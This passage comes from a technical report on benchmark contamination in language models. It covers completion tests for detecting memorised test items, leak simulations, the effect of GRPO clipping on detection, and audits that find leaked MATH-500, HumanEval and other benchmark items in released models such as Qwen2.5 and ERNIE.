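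The inserted texts made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. They included questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model must choose which of two things a sentence refers to. Each item was inserted whole, as its own document, so the insertion was tidier than a real leak in that respect.

Memorisation was closely tied to the exact text. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on these questions when tested in the other format than on questions they had never seen. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. A completion test should therefore use the format in which an item probably appeared online, including its answer options and punctuation.

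The timing of a leak also affects the result. The Hubble models did not retain early leaks, but texts inserted only in the last quarter of training left stronger traces than the same texts spread over the whole run. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra training on new text made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the MATH solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems had the same effect on models trained on more than ten copies of the test set. A developer could therefore unintentionally weaken the evidence of a leak by continuing to train the model.

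### Long solutions

Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out how the length of a solution affects a model's chance of reproducing it. In most of their models, the average surprise falls along a solution in a regular way:

surprise at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here E is the level to which surprise falls late in a long solution, A sets how far above that level it starts, and α sets how quickly it falls. Adding up the surprises gives the approximate probability of generating all T tokens by sampling:

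P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

The outcome depends mainly on whether E is close to zero and whether α is above 1. The table applies the formula to invented values, with A = 1 throughout.

| E | α | Probability of 100 correct tokens | Probability of 400 correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.000008 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 0.000009 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

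In models with little contamination, E is above zero and the chance of an exact reproduction shrinks exponentially with length. With heavy contamination, E is close to zero. If α is also above 1, the risk of an error falls so quickly that 400 tokens are almost as easy to reproduce as 100. A test that accepts only perfect completions could therefore detect nothing at one level of contamination and a great deal at a slightly higher level.

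Accuracy also depends on the decoding method. Temperature controls how randomly a program picks each token, from greedy decoding at zero to sampling from the model's own probabilities at one. When the largest model's training data contained 316 copies, raising the temperature from zero to one reduced its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. At 1,000 copies, overall accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40.

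All these results come from one benchmark and from models far smaller than those in general use. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the results might differ for coding or creative writing.

### Leaked multiple-choice questions

*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* measures how well a completion test separates leaked questions from others in the same benchmark. For each of four models, the researchers selected 600 questions that the model answered wrongly and predicted less well than the average question. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and then ran the completion test on all 600.

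The test is a variant of n-gram accuracy. The model receives the question and must write the first answer option. It then receives the question with the true first option and must write the second, and so on. An option counts as reproduced if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.75, and the test flags a question if the model reproduces at least one of its four options. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

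| Model | Leaked MMLU questions flagged | Other MMLU questions flagged | Leaked HellaSwag questions flagged | Other HellaSwag questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 41% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 37% | 100% | 0% |

The test found nearly all the leaks in both benchmarks, but on MMLU it also flagged between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions that had not leaked. Many MMLU options follow a formula. For example, all the questions on moral scenarios offer the same combinations of "Wrong" and "Not wrong", so a model can learn the options for all of them by training on a few. HellaSwag's options are whole sentences that continue a story, and a model is unlikely to guess them word for word.

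The researchers chose the one-option threshold using the same questions on which they report the results, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. Choosing questions that were hard to predict should also have kept false alarms down. Ten passes over a few hundred questions is concentrated exposure, although mixing in other text did not noticeably change the results. The experiment is good evidence that the test detects questions a model has seen recently and repeatedly, but weak evidence about whether it detects a question seen once, early in pre-training.

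The models still answered some leaked questions wrongly, both in the simulation and when the researchers ran the test on whole benchmarks with released models. Among the released models, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 4% of its flagged MMLU questions wrongly, GPT-4o 13%, Llama-3.1-8B 49% and DeepSeek-7B 61%. Given the false-alarm rates, some of those questions had probably never leaked, so these percentages are not error rates for known leaks.

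They suggest the cause is a mismatch between training and evaluation. Training teaches the model to continue the text of a question and its options, while the evaluation compares the probabilities of the answer letters. A model can memorise a question's exact wording without learning which letter is right, as in the question-only training of the LogProber experiment.

### Reinforcement learning after a leak

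Many recent models go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests whether this step can hide an earlier leak. The researchers split six mathematics and science benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30,000 ordinary examples and nine copies of each question from one half, paired with worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The questions in the other half served as true negatives.

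They then applied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, to new problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more probable.

They ran ten detection methods before and after this stage and measured each with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unleaked one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the average AUROC over the six benchmarks for four of the methods.

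| What the method measures | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Response's log-probability relative to another model's | 87.3% | 63.6% |
| Least probable fifth of the response's tokens | 84.9% | 67.8% |
| Most probable fifth of the response's tokens | 77.9% | 51.0% |
| Completion of the question from an 80% prefix | 55.9% | 55.1% |

Before GRPO, the leak gave the contaminated model a 7.4-point advantage on the benchmarks over a version fine-tuned only on ordinary examples, and 6.3 points of that advantage remained after both had gone through GRPO. In a parallel experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra fine-tuning on ordinary examples did not hide the leak, so forgetting does not seem to be the explanation.

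The researchers trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that correct but unusual answers are more common on questions the model has not seen. Clipping removes much of the influence of those answers, so training raises the model's confidence in its typical correct answers. Confidence rises more on the unseen questions, where it started lower, and this narrows the gap that the detectors rely on. On the Qwen model, GRPO reduced the AUROC of a method based on average log-probability by 14 points with clipping, but by only 2 points without it.

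However, the prefix-completion test performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had trained the models to predict only the responses, as in the answer-only training of the LogProber experiment, so they had little memory of the questions' wording for GRPO to obscure. The experiment does not show how reinforcement learning affects a model's memory of questions it memorised in pre-training. Testing that would require a model that could complete the questions before reinforcement learning.

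The study also used a weak version of the test. The models tended to start answering the question when given less than 80% of it, so the researchers used a long prefix that left few words to predict. They scored the models' own continuations rather than using teacher forcing on the question.

In other respects, the setup is fairly close to how a developer might deliberately contaminate a reasoning model. The models are a practical size, and worked solutions from a stronger model are ordinary training material. The longest reinforcement learning run had only 156 steps, far fewer than some open reasoning models go through, and detection was still getting worse when it ended.

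A leak at the end of training was just as hard to detect. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was already a reasoning model, only on leaked questions with worked solutions. Its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The completion test had an AUROC of 50.3%, and the average log-probability of the responses was only somewhat better, at 62.6%. The model's confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the benchmarks as on the leaked half, which suggests that it learned a way of solving such problems as well as the particular solutions.

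## What the test has found in released models

### Qwen2.5 and the mathematics benchmarks

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model from Alibaba, even when the rewards were random. Training with random rewards did little for Llama.

Wu and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so strong at mathematics that almost any training helps it, or it might have memorised the test problems in pre-training, so that the extra training only made the memorised answers easier to bring out. To check for memorisation, they gave the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem, had it complete the rest with greedy decoding, and counted exact matches.

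The table gives the percentage of exact matches at 40%, 60% and 80%, in that order. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and Minerva Math is a set of university-level science problems.

| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 39.2 / 54.6 / 65.8 | 8.2 / 21.2 / 40.2 | 0.6 / 3.8 / 17.8 |
| AMC (83) | 36.1 / 42.2 / 55.4 | 28.9 / 33.7 / 49.4 | 0 / 0 / 4.8 |
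| AIME 2024 (30) | 16.7 / 20.0 / 56.7 | 10.0 / 13.3 / 30.0 | 0 / 0 / 13.3 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0 / 0.4 / 2.9 | 0 / 0.4 / 2.9 | 0 / 0 / 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0 / 0 / 16.7 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100) | 0 / 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 0 / 4.0 | 0 / 0 / 5.0 |

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 273 of the 500 problems. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, did so for 19. Llama's count roughly estimates how many of these problems a model can complete by guessing, but it may be too high because Llama could have seen some of them too.

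AIME 2025 and the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench are newer than all three models, and none of the models completed any of their problems when given the first 60% of the text. If Qwen2.5's completions came from mathematical skill, it should have completed at least a few. Many MATH-500 problems are short and therefore easier to complete, but Llama mostly failed on the same problems.

Results with an 80% prefix are weaker evidence of memorisation, because every model completed the text of some problems that could not have been in its training data. Anand likewise found that exact match with an 80% prefix flags 8.6% of recent AIME problems.

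A benchmark's age alone does not predict whether models can recall it. Minerva Math dates from 2022, yet each Qwen2.5 model completed only one of the benchmark's 272 problems when given the first 60% of the problem's text.

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen3, the next generation. The table shows exact matches on MATH-500 from a 60% prefix.

| Size | Base model | Model after further training |
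|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 7.4% |

Recall rises with size in the base models and is much lower in the versions that Alibaba trained further for use as assistants. A tester with access only to those versions would have measured recall only slightly above Llama's 3.8%. None of the six Qwen3 models completed an AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problem when given the first 60% of it.

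### Answers to unfinished problems

Wu and colleagues added a second measure, partial-prompt answer accuracy, to look for memorised answers as well as questions. The model again receives only the opening of a problem and writes a free continuation. It scores a point if the continuation contains the correct final answer, even if the missing text is not reproduced. The table shows the results on MATH-500 without a chat template.

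| Model | Whole problem | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

Wu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of problems correctly from the first 60% of their text, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. The Llama base model is a poor control because it solved almost none of the problems even when given the full text. Its instruction-tuned version is a better control. It kept about a third of its full score when the problems were cut to 60%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

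The instruction-tuned Llama's 15% also shows that a model can answer some unfinished problems without having memorised them. The missing text may be only an instruction on how to write the answer, or a question that is obvious from the opening. Many answers are also small whole numbers that a model can guess correctly. Llama3.1-8B, given the first 40% of one AIME 2025 problem, reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

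On newer problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost most of its score when the text was incomplete. It answered 16.7% of AIME 2025 problems when given the full text and none when given only the first 60%. On LiveMathBench, its score fell from 7% to 2%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's continuations of older problems often contained coherent reasoning, and some included valid Python code that had not been run. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included web pages with the problems and their full solutions. But the model did not always answer the problems it had memorised. Given the first 60% of each of the thirty AIME 2024 problems, it reproduced the rest of six and answered four correctly. It also answered only four correctly when given the full text of all thirty.

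*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) extends the test to a larger model. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-32B answered 60% of MATH-500 and 3.3% of AIME 2025. The Qwen models showed no consistent advantage on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. This makes it less likely that Qwen is simply good at finishing questions of any kind.

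### Why random rewards seemed to work

Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again saw its MATH-500 score rise. Part of the gain came from the model getting used to the chat template, which brought its score back towards a level it could already reach without one. The base model scored 72.2% without a template but only 50.6% with one, so a researcher who used the template would have underestimated its starting ability.

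They attribute the rest to memorised answers and to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Let *r* be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With a typical setting of 0.2, the limits are *r* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.2. When rewards are random, their direct effects cancel out on average, but clipping leaves a bias that raises a token's probability if *r* has fallen below 0.8 and lowers it if *r* has risen above 1.2.

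For a token with an old probability of 0.5, these limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and training can correct movement in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the bias can only raise the token's probability. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely, and on MATH-500 these included the digits of its final answers.

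To see what happens without a leak, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps from random numbers. They call the set RandomCalculation. The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward that required an exact answer would almost never be given. They used a graded reward instead, where *a* is the model's answer, *b* the true one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

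reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. An exact answer earned a reward of 1, and an answer far from the correct one earned close to 0. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it outperformed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought little or no lasting gain, and inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

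Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards. The two sets of responses had a ROUGE-L of 0.60 on MATH-500, compared with 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They conclude that the training brought out memorised answers and that their results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in subject, answers and reward, as well as in being new. The clipping argument also applies to any answer the model is confident of, whether memorised or worked out. A closer comparison would use new competition problems that Qwen2.5 can already solve with confidence. The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500 is stronger than the evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect of random rewards.

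*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) applies the completion test before and after training models with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, its completions also became much more accurate. Completions improved less in Qwen3-8B and did not improve significantly in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. These results would be expected if the training made memorised text easier to retrieve.

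The same rise appeared on Minerva Math, which the paper also treats as contaminated. Wu and colleagues had found almost no exact completions there, so some of the rise may come from a change in how the trained model continues unfinished text.

### Whole test items that were not in the prompt

The tests above all give the model part of the item it has to complete, so the model might infer the rest from that prefix instead of recalling it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids this objection.

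Researchers usually evaluate a base model by giving it a few solved examples and then a new question. After answering, the model tends to keep writing questions and answers in the same style, and a program normally cuts it off. Qin and colleagues let it continue to a fixed length limit, then searched the extra text for items from the same test set that were not already in the prompt.

The matching rule requires the model to reproduce the complete question, all of its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. Differences in capitals and spacing do not matter, but paraphrases and equivalent answers do not count. For HumanEval, the model has to write the full task description and the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that passes the tests is not a match. Each item counts once, however often the model writes it.

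DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base were tested on 20 benchmarks. All four are Chinese base models with between 280 and 310 billion parameters. Baidu had compared its model with the other three at its launch on 5 November 2026 and claimed the best results for its size, according to 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026).

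The table shows the share of each test set that the models reproduced under the strict rule. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
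| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model could not plausibly guess a new question, all four options and the right answer from an unrelated question. In one HumanEval run, ERNIE answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the original misspelling "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote were complete matches, in the order of the test set. This suggests that the training data contained the test file or a copy that kept its order. It does not show whether Baidu included the file deliberately.

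WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers. One sentence says that Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so someone "always got the easier cases", and its pair has "harder" in place of "easier". A model given one sentence can produce the other without having memorised it. All four models have similar rates on WinoGrande, and Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of a leak. DROP, a reading benchmark, may have a similar weakness, because several questions share a passage and the prompt can already contain the passage that a match requires. The four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP.

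### Why 0% on MATH-500 does not mean no exposure

Qin and colleagues warn that zero matches do not show that the training data were clean. ERNIE reproduced ten MATH-500 problems word for word, and DeepSeek and MiMo reproduced four each, but none of these counted as matches because the exact reference answer did not follow.

The method can also miss a memorised item because the model has to produce it without a cue. MATH-500 is a random tenth of the original MATH test set. If a model had memorised the whole test set in its original order and continued from one problem to the next, only about one in ten of the problems it wrote would be in MATH-500. Each run also stopped after 1,152 tokens, some of which the model used to solve the question in the prompt.

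A prefix test gives the model a cue for every item, so it may detect memorised text that the model would never write without one. A test without cues is more likely to miss such text, but a complete item written without a cue is stronger evidence of memorisation, so it would be worth running both tests on these four models.

A model can score low under the strict rule even if it has memorised almost every question, so the strict score alone can understate leakage. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from HumanEval's. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% with the matching solution.

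### Scores with the leaked items marked wrong

Qin and colleagues also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score. They took each model's ordinary benchmark results and marked every detected leaked item as wrong, without changing the total number of items. The table shows the averages over all 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
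| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose little, and even those losses are overstated, because more than a third of them come from WinoGrande, where the matches are not evidence of leakage.

The adjusted score counts every leaked item as wrong, including the easy ones, so it does not estimate what a model would have scored without the leak. Dividing the adjusted score by the share of items that did not match gives the model's accuracy on those items, which is a useful comparison.

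| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items without a detected leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86–87% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark, so the leak probably raised ERNIE's score, unless the leaked questions were easier. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's accuracy was almost as high on the other questions as on the leaked ones. It may be good at these questions anyway, since the other models scored between 88% and 96% with no detected leaks. But some of the remaining questions may also have leaked without the test detecting it.

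The leak affects more than the rankings, because other researchers build on base models. In *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu recommends the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods. A researcher who trains it further and tests it on GSM8K could mistake better retrieval of memorised answers for better reasoning, the same problem as with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500.

### Riddles with the trick removed

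The adjusted score cannot show whether memorising an item changed the model's answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the question so that the familiar answer became wrong.

One study collected 30 riddles from the internet and edited each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Nine models answered each version ten times, averaging 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A group of 100 adults did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

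Fascendini and colleagues adapted Wu and colleagues' test to find out whether the models had memorised the original riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and told it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% after piloting four lengths, because a 20% prefix was often too short to identify the riddle and a 60% prefix left mostly a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They counted a completion as near-verbatim if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.8.

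| Model | Near-verbatim completions | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
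| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that recalled more riddles were also more accurate on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. However, the comparison covers only nine models, and stronger models may simply be better at both tasks.

The comparison of individual riddles is more convincing. Fascendini and colleagues used a regression that allowed for differences in overall accuracy between models and between riddles. When recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high for the original and 0.76 times as high for its altered version. These ratios correspond, for example, to a rise in accuracy from 80% to about 85% on originals and a fall from 50% to about 43% on altered versions. If recall were only a sign of a capable model or an easy riddle, it should have gone with higher accuracy on both versions.

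Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86% of the altered versions correctly, compared with 34.6% for Claude. Recall therefore does not have to cause errors on the altered versions.

The recall scores are weaker evidence of memorisation than Fascendini and colleagues suggest. They say that a model could recover the missing text only by retrieval, but they did not test the models on newly written riddles. Some of the original riddles are very short. One begins "Has keys but can't", and a model could predict "open locks. What am I?" from a general knowledge of riddles. Longer riddles are better evidence, and all nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost word for word.

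## How often the test is wrong

A completion test can flag an item the model never saw if the rest of the text is easy to guess, and it can miss an item that was in the training data. Most studies of released models report how many benchmark items a model completes but measure neither kind of error. In November 2026 Anand, a researcher at Meta, published an audit that looks for both.

### Seven models and four predictions

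Anand ran the test on seven open-weight models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They were two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math base models.

Anand tested for memorisation of MATH-500 and used the 60 AIME problems of 2025 and 2026 as true negatives. The 2026 problems are newer than every model tested, but the 2025 problems are less certain negatives because Qwen3 and Olmo 3 came out after them. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, also found that problems similar to several of the 2025 ones were online before the contest.

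Anand cut each problem at 40%, 60% and 80% of its words, as Wu and colleagues had done, and scored the completions by exact match and by the ROUGE-L rule described earlier, which flags any completion that scores at least 0.75.

Before the main experiment, Anand wrote down four predictions for the 60% prefix. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing predictions to fit the results.

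| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Every model has a higher flag rate on MATH-500 when 8 words or fewer remain than when 15 or more do, and Olmo 3's rate is at least three times as high | Held |
| At least 30% of flags disappear after an allowance for the style that problems share | Failed, at 21% |
| No model exactly completes more than one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems | Held, with no completions |
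| After the same allowance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a higher flag rate than Olmo 3 | Held, at 19.6% against 6.0% |

### Short remainders

The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems that the ROUGE-L rule flagged at a 60% prefix, grouped by the number of words left to predict.

| Model | 8 or fewer (178 problems) | 9–14 (162) | 15–24 (105) | 25 or more (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
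| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

Between 49% and 73% of each model's flags came from problems with eight words or fewer left. Those flags aren't necessarily false alarms, because a model that had memorised every problem imperfectly would also do better on short remainders, which give it fewer chances to make a mistake. But the pattern holds in all four families, and five of the seven models had no flags among the longest remainders. The 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is only three problems out of 55.

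The length of the remainder also complicates comparisons between benchmarks. At a 60% prefix, the median remainder is 22 words in Minerva Math and 11 in MATH-500. The models Anand tested had flag rates of only 0.4% to 3.3% on Minerva Math, and the Qwen2.5 models Wu and colleagues tested completed almost none of it. The longer remainders may partly explain these low rates.

Stock endings may cause some false alarms. One of them, "Express your answer as a common fraction", occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. To measure their effect, Anand compared each completion with the remainders of *other* problems of similar length, and kept a flag only if the completion matched its own remainder better than it matched 99% of the others. This removed 21% of the 384 flags, fewer than Anand had predicted. Most of the flagged remainders were therefore predictable from their own problem. The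 last few words often restate a quantity that the prefix has already defined, so a competent reader could supply them.

### False alarms on new problems

On the AIME problems, exact match produced no false alarms with 40% or 60% prefixes. With 80% prefixes, it flagged 8.6% of the 420 combinations of model and problem. The ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1% at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix can leave only that request to predict.

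Possible exposure to the 2025 problems does not explain the false alarms. On AIME 2026 alone, exact match at 80% still flagged 6.2% of model-problem combinations, including at least one for every model. Across both years, the three models newer than AIME 2025 exactly completed 14 of 180 problems (7.8%), and the four older models exactly completed 22 of 240 (9.2%).

Exact match produced no false alarms at 60%, which is encouraging, but Anand's 95% confidence interval of 0% to 0.9% is too narrow. It treats the 420 combinations of model and problem as independent, but they come from only 60 problems, and a problem with an easy ending is easy for all seven models. For any one model, no false alarms in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

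### Why subtracting the false alarms is only rough

A tester might try to correct a benchmark result by subtracting the model's completion rate on new problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exactly completed 8.8% of MATH-500 and none of the unseen AIME problems, a difference of 8.8 points. Given the first 80%, it completed 25.4% of MATH-500 and 13.3% of AIME, a difference of 12.1 points. The longer prefix raised the MATH-500 rate by 16.6 points, but it also raised the AIME rate by 13.3 points, so most of the MATH-500 increase could be guesswork.

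The table gives the same calculation at 80% for all seven models.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 and 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.4% | 13.3% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 16.4% | 11.7% | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.4% | 6.7% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.0% | 1.7% | 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.2% | 5.0% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 12.6% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
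| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 11.7% | −0.7 |

Olmo 3's negative result shows that the test has some error, since memorisation cannot be negative. One source of error is the small number of new problems. The 13.3% rate is eight problems out of 60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 24%. The true difference for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could therefore be between about 1 and 18 percentage points, even if the MATH-500 rate were exact.

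AIME problems have their own stock endings, and many MATH-500 problems have very little text left to complete after the prefix. A model might therefore correctly complete 13% of the problems in one set without having memorised them, and 5% or 20% in the other.

Even with perfectly matched problems, the difference would not be the share of memorised items. Let *m* be that share, *h* the chance that the model completes a memorised item, and *f* the chance that it completes an unseen one:

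observed rate = m × h + (1 − m) × f

Subtracting *f* from the completion rate leaves m × (h − f), which is smaller than the memorised share *m* unless the model completes every memorised item (h = 1) and never guesses an unseen one (f = 0). If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed every memorised item at 80%, *m* would be (0.254 − 0.133) / (1 − 0.133), or about 14%. If it completed only half of them, *m* would be about 33%, and the test itself cannot show which value of *h* is right.

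### Calibration against other model families

Since most false alarms come from the wording of individual problems, Anand also used other models' completions of the same problem as a control. If models from several families can finish a sentence, it is probably easy to finish. A flag counts as "specific" only if the other families' median score on the same problem is below 0.5.

Model A can stand for the other families in the earlier baker example. With an 80% prefix, both models scored 0.80, so Model B's flag would not be specific. With a 40% prefix, Model B scored 0.93 and Model A scored 0.33, so the flag would be specific.

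| MATH-500 problems flagged | 40% prefix | 60% prefix | 80% prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | 13.0% | 22.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific flags | 9.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, specific flags | 3.6% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| The other five models, specific flags | 0.2–0.8% | 0.6–1.6% | 1.0–3.4% |

The calibration removes most flags from the other families but leaves a clear signal in Qwen2.5. As the prefix gets longer, the total number of flags nearly triples, but this signal barely grows. One would expect this if most of the extra flags were guesses and most of those left after calibration reflected memorisation.

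The method measures only what one family memorised and the others did not. If every developer had trained on the same leaked file, all the models would complete the same items and the calibration would exclude them. Of the five control models for Qwen2.5, two are Qwen3 models and two are distilled from Qwen2.5-Math, so the families in the audit are not fully independent. The calibration may therefore have excluded some problems that the whole Qwen line memorised, and 11.4% could be too low. Adding models such as Llama or Gemma, which come from unrelated developers, would strengthen the control.

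### Leaks that the test may miss

Results from the two distilled models suggest that the test could miss a leak after distillation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completes 54.6% of MATH-500 from a 60% prefix. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained from that model, completes 2.6%. Its rate of specific flags does not exceed 3.4% at any prefix length.

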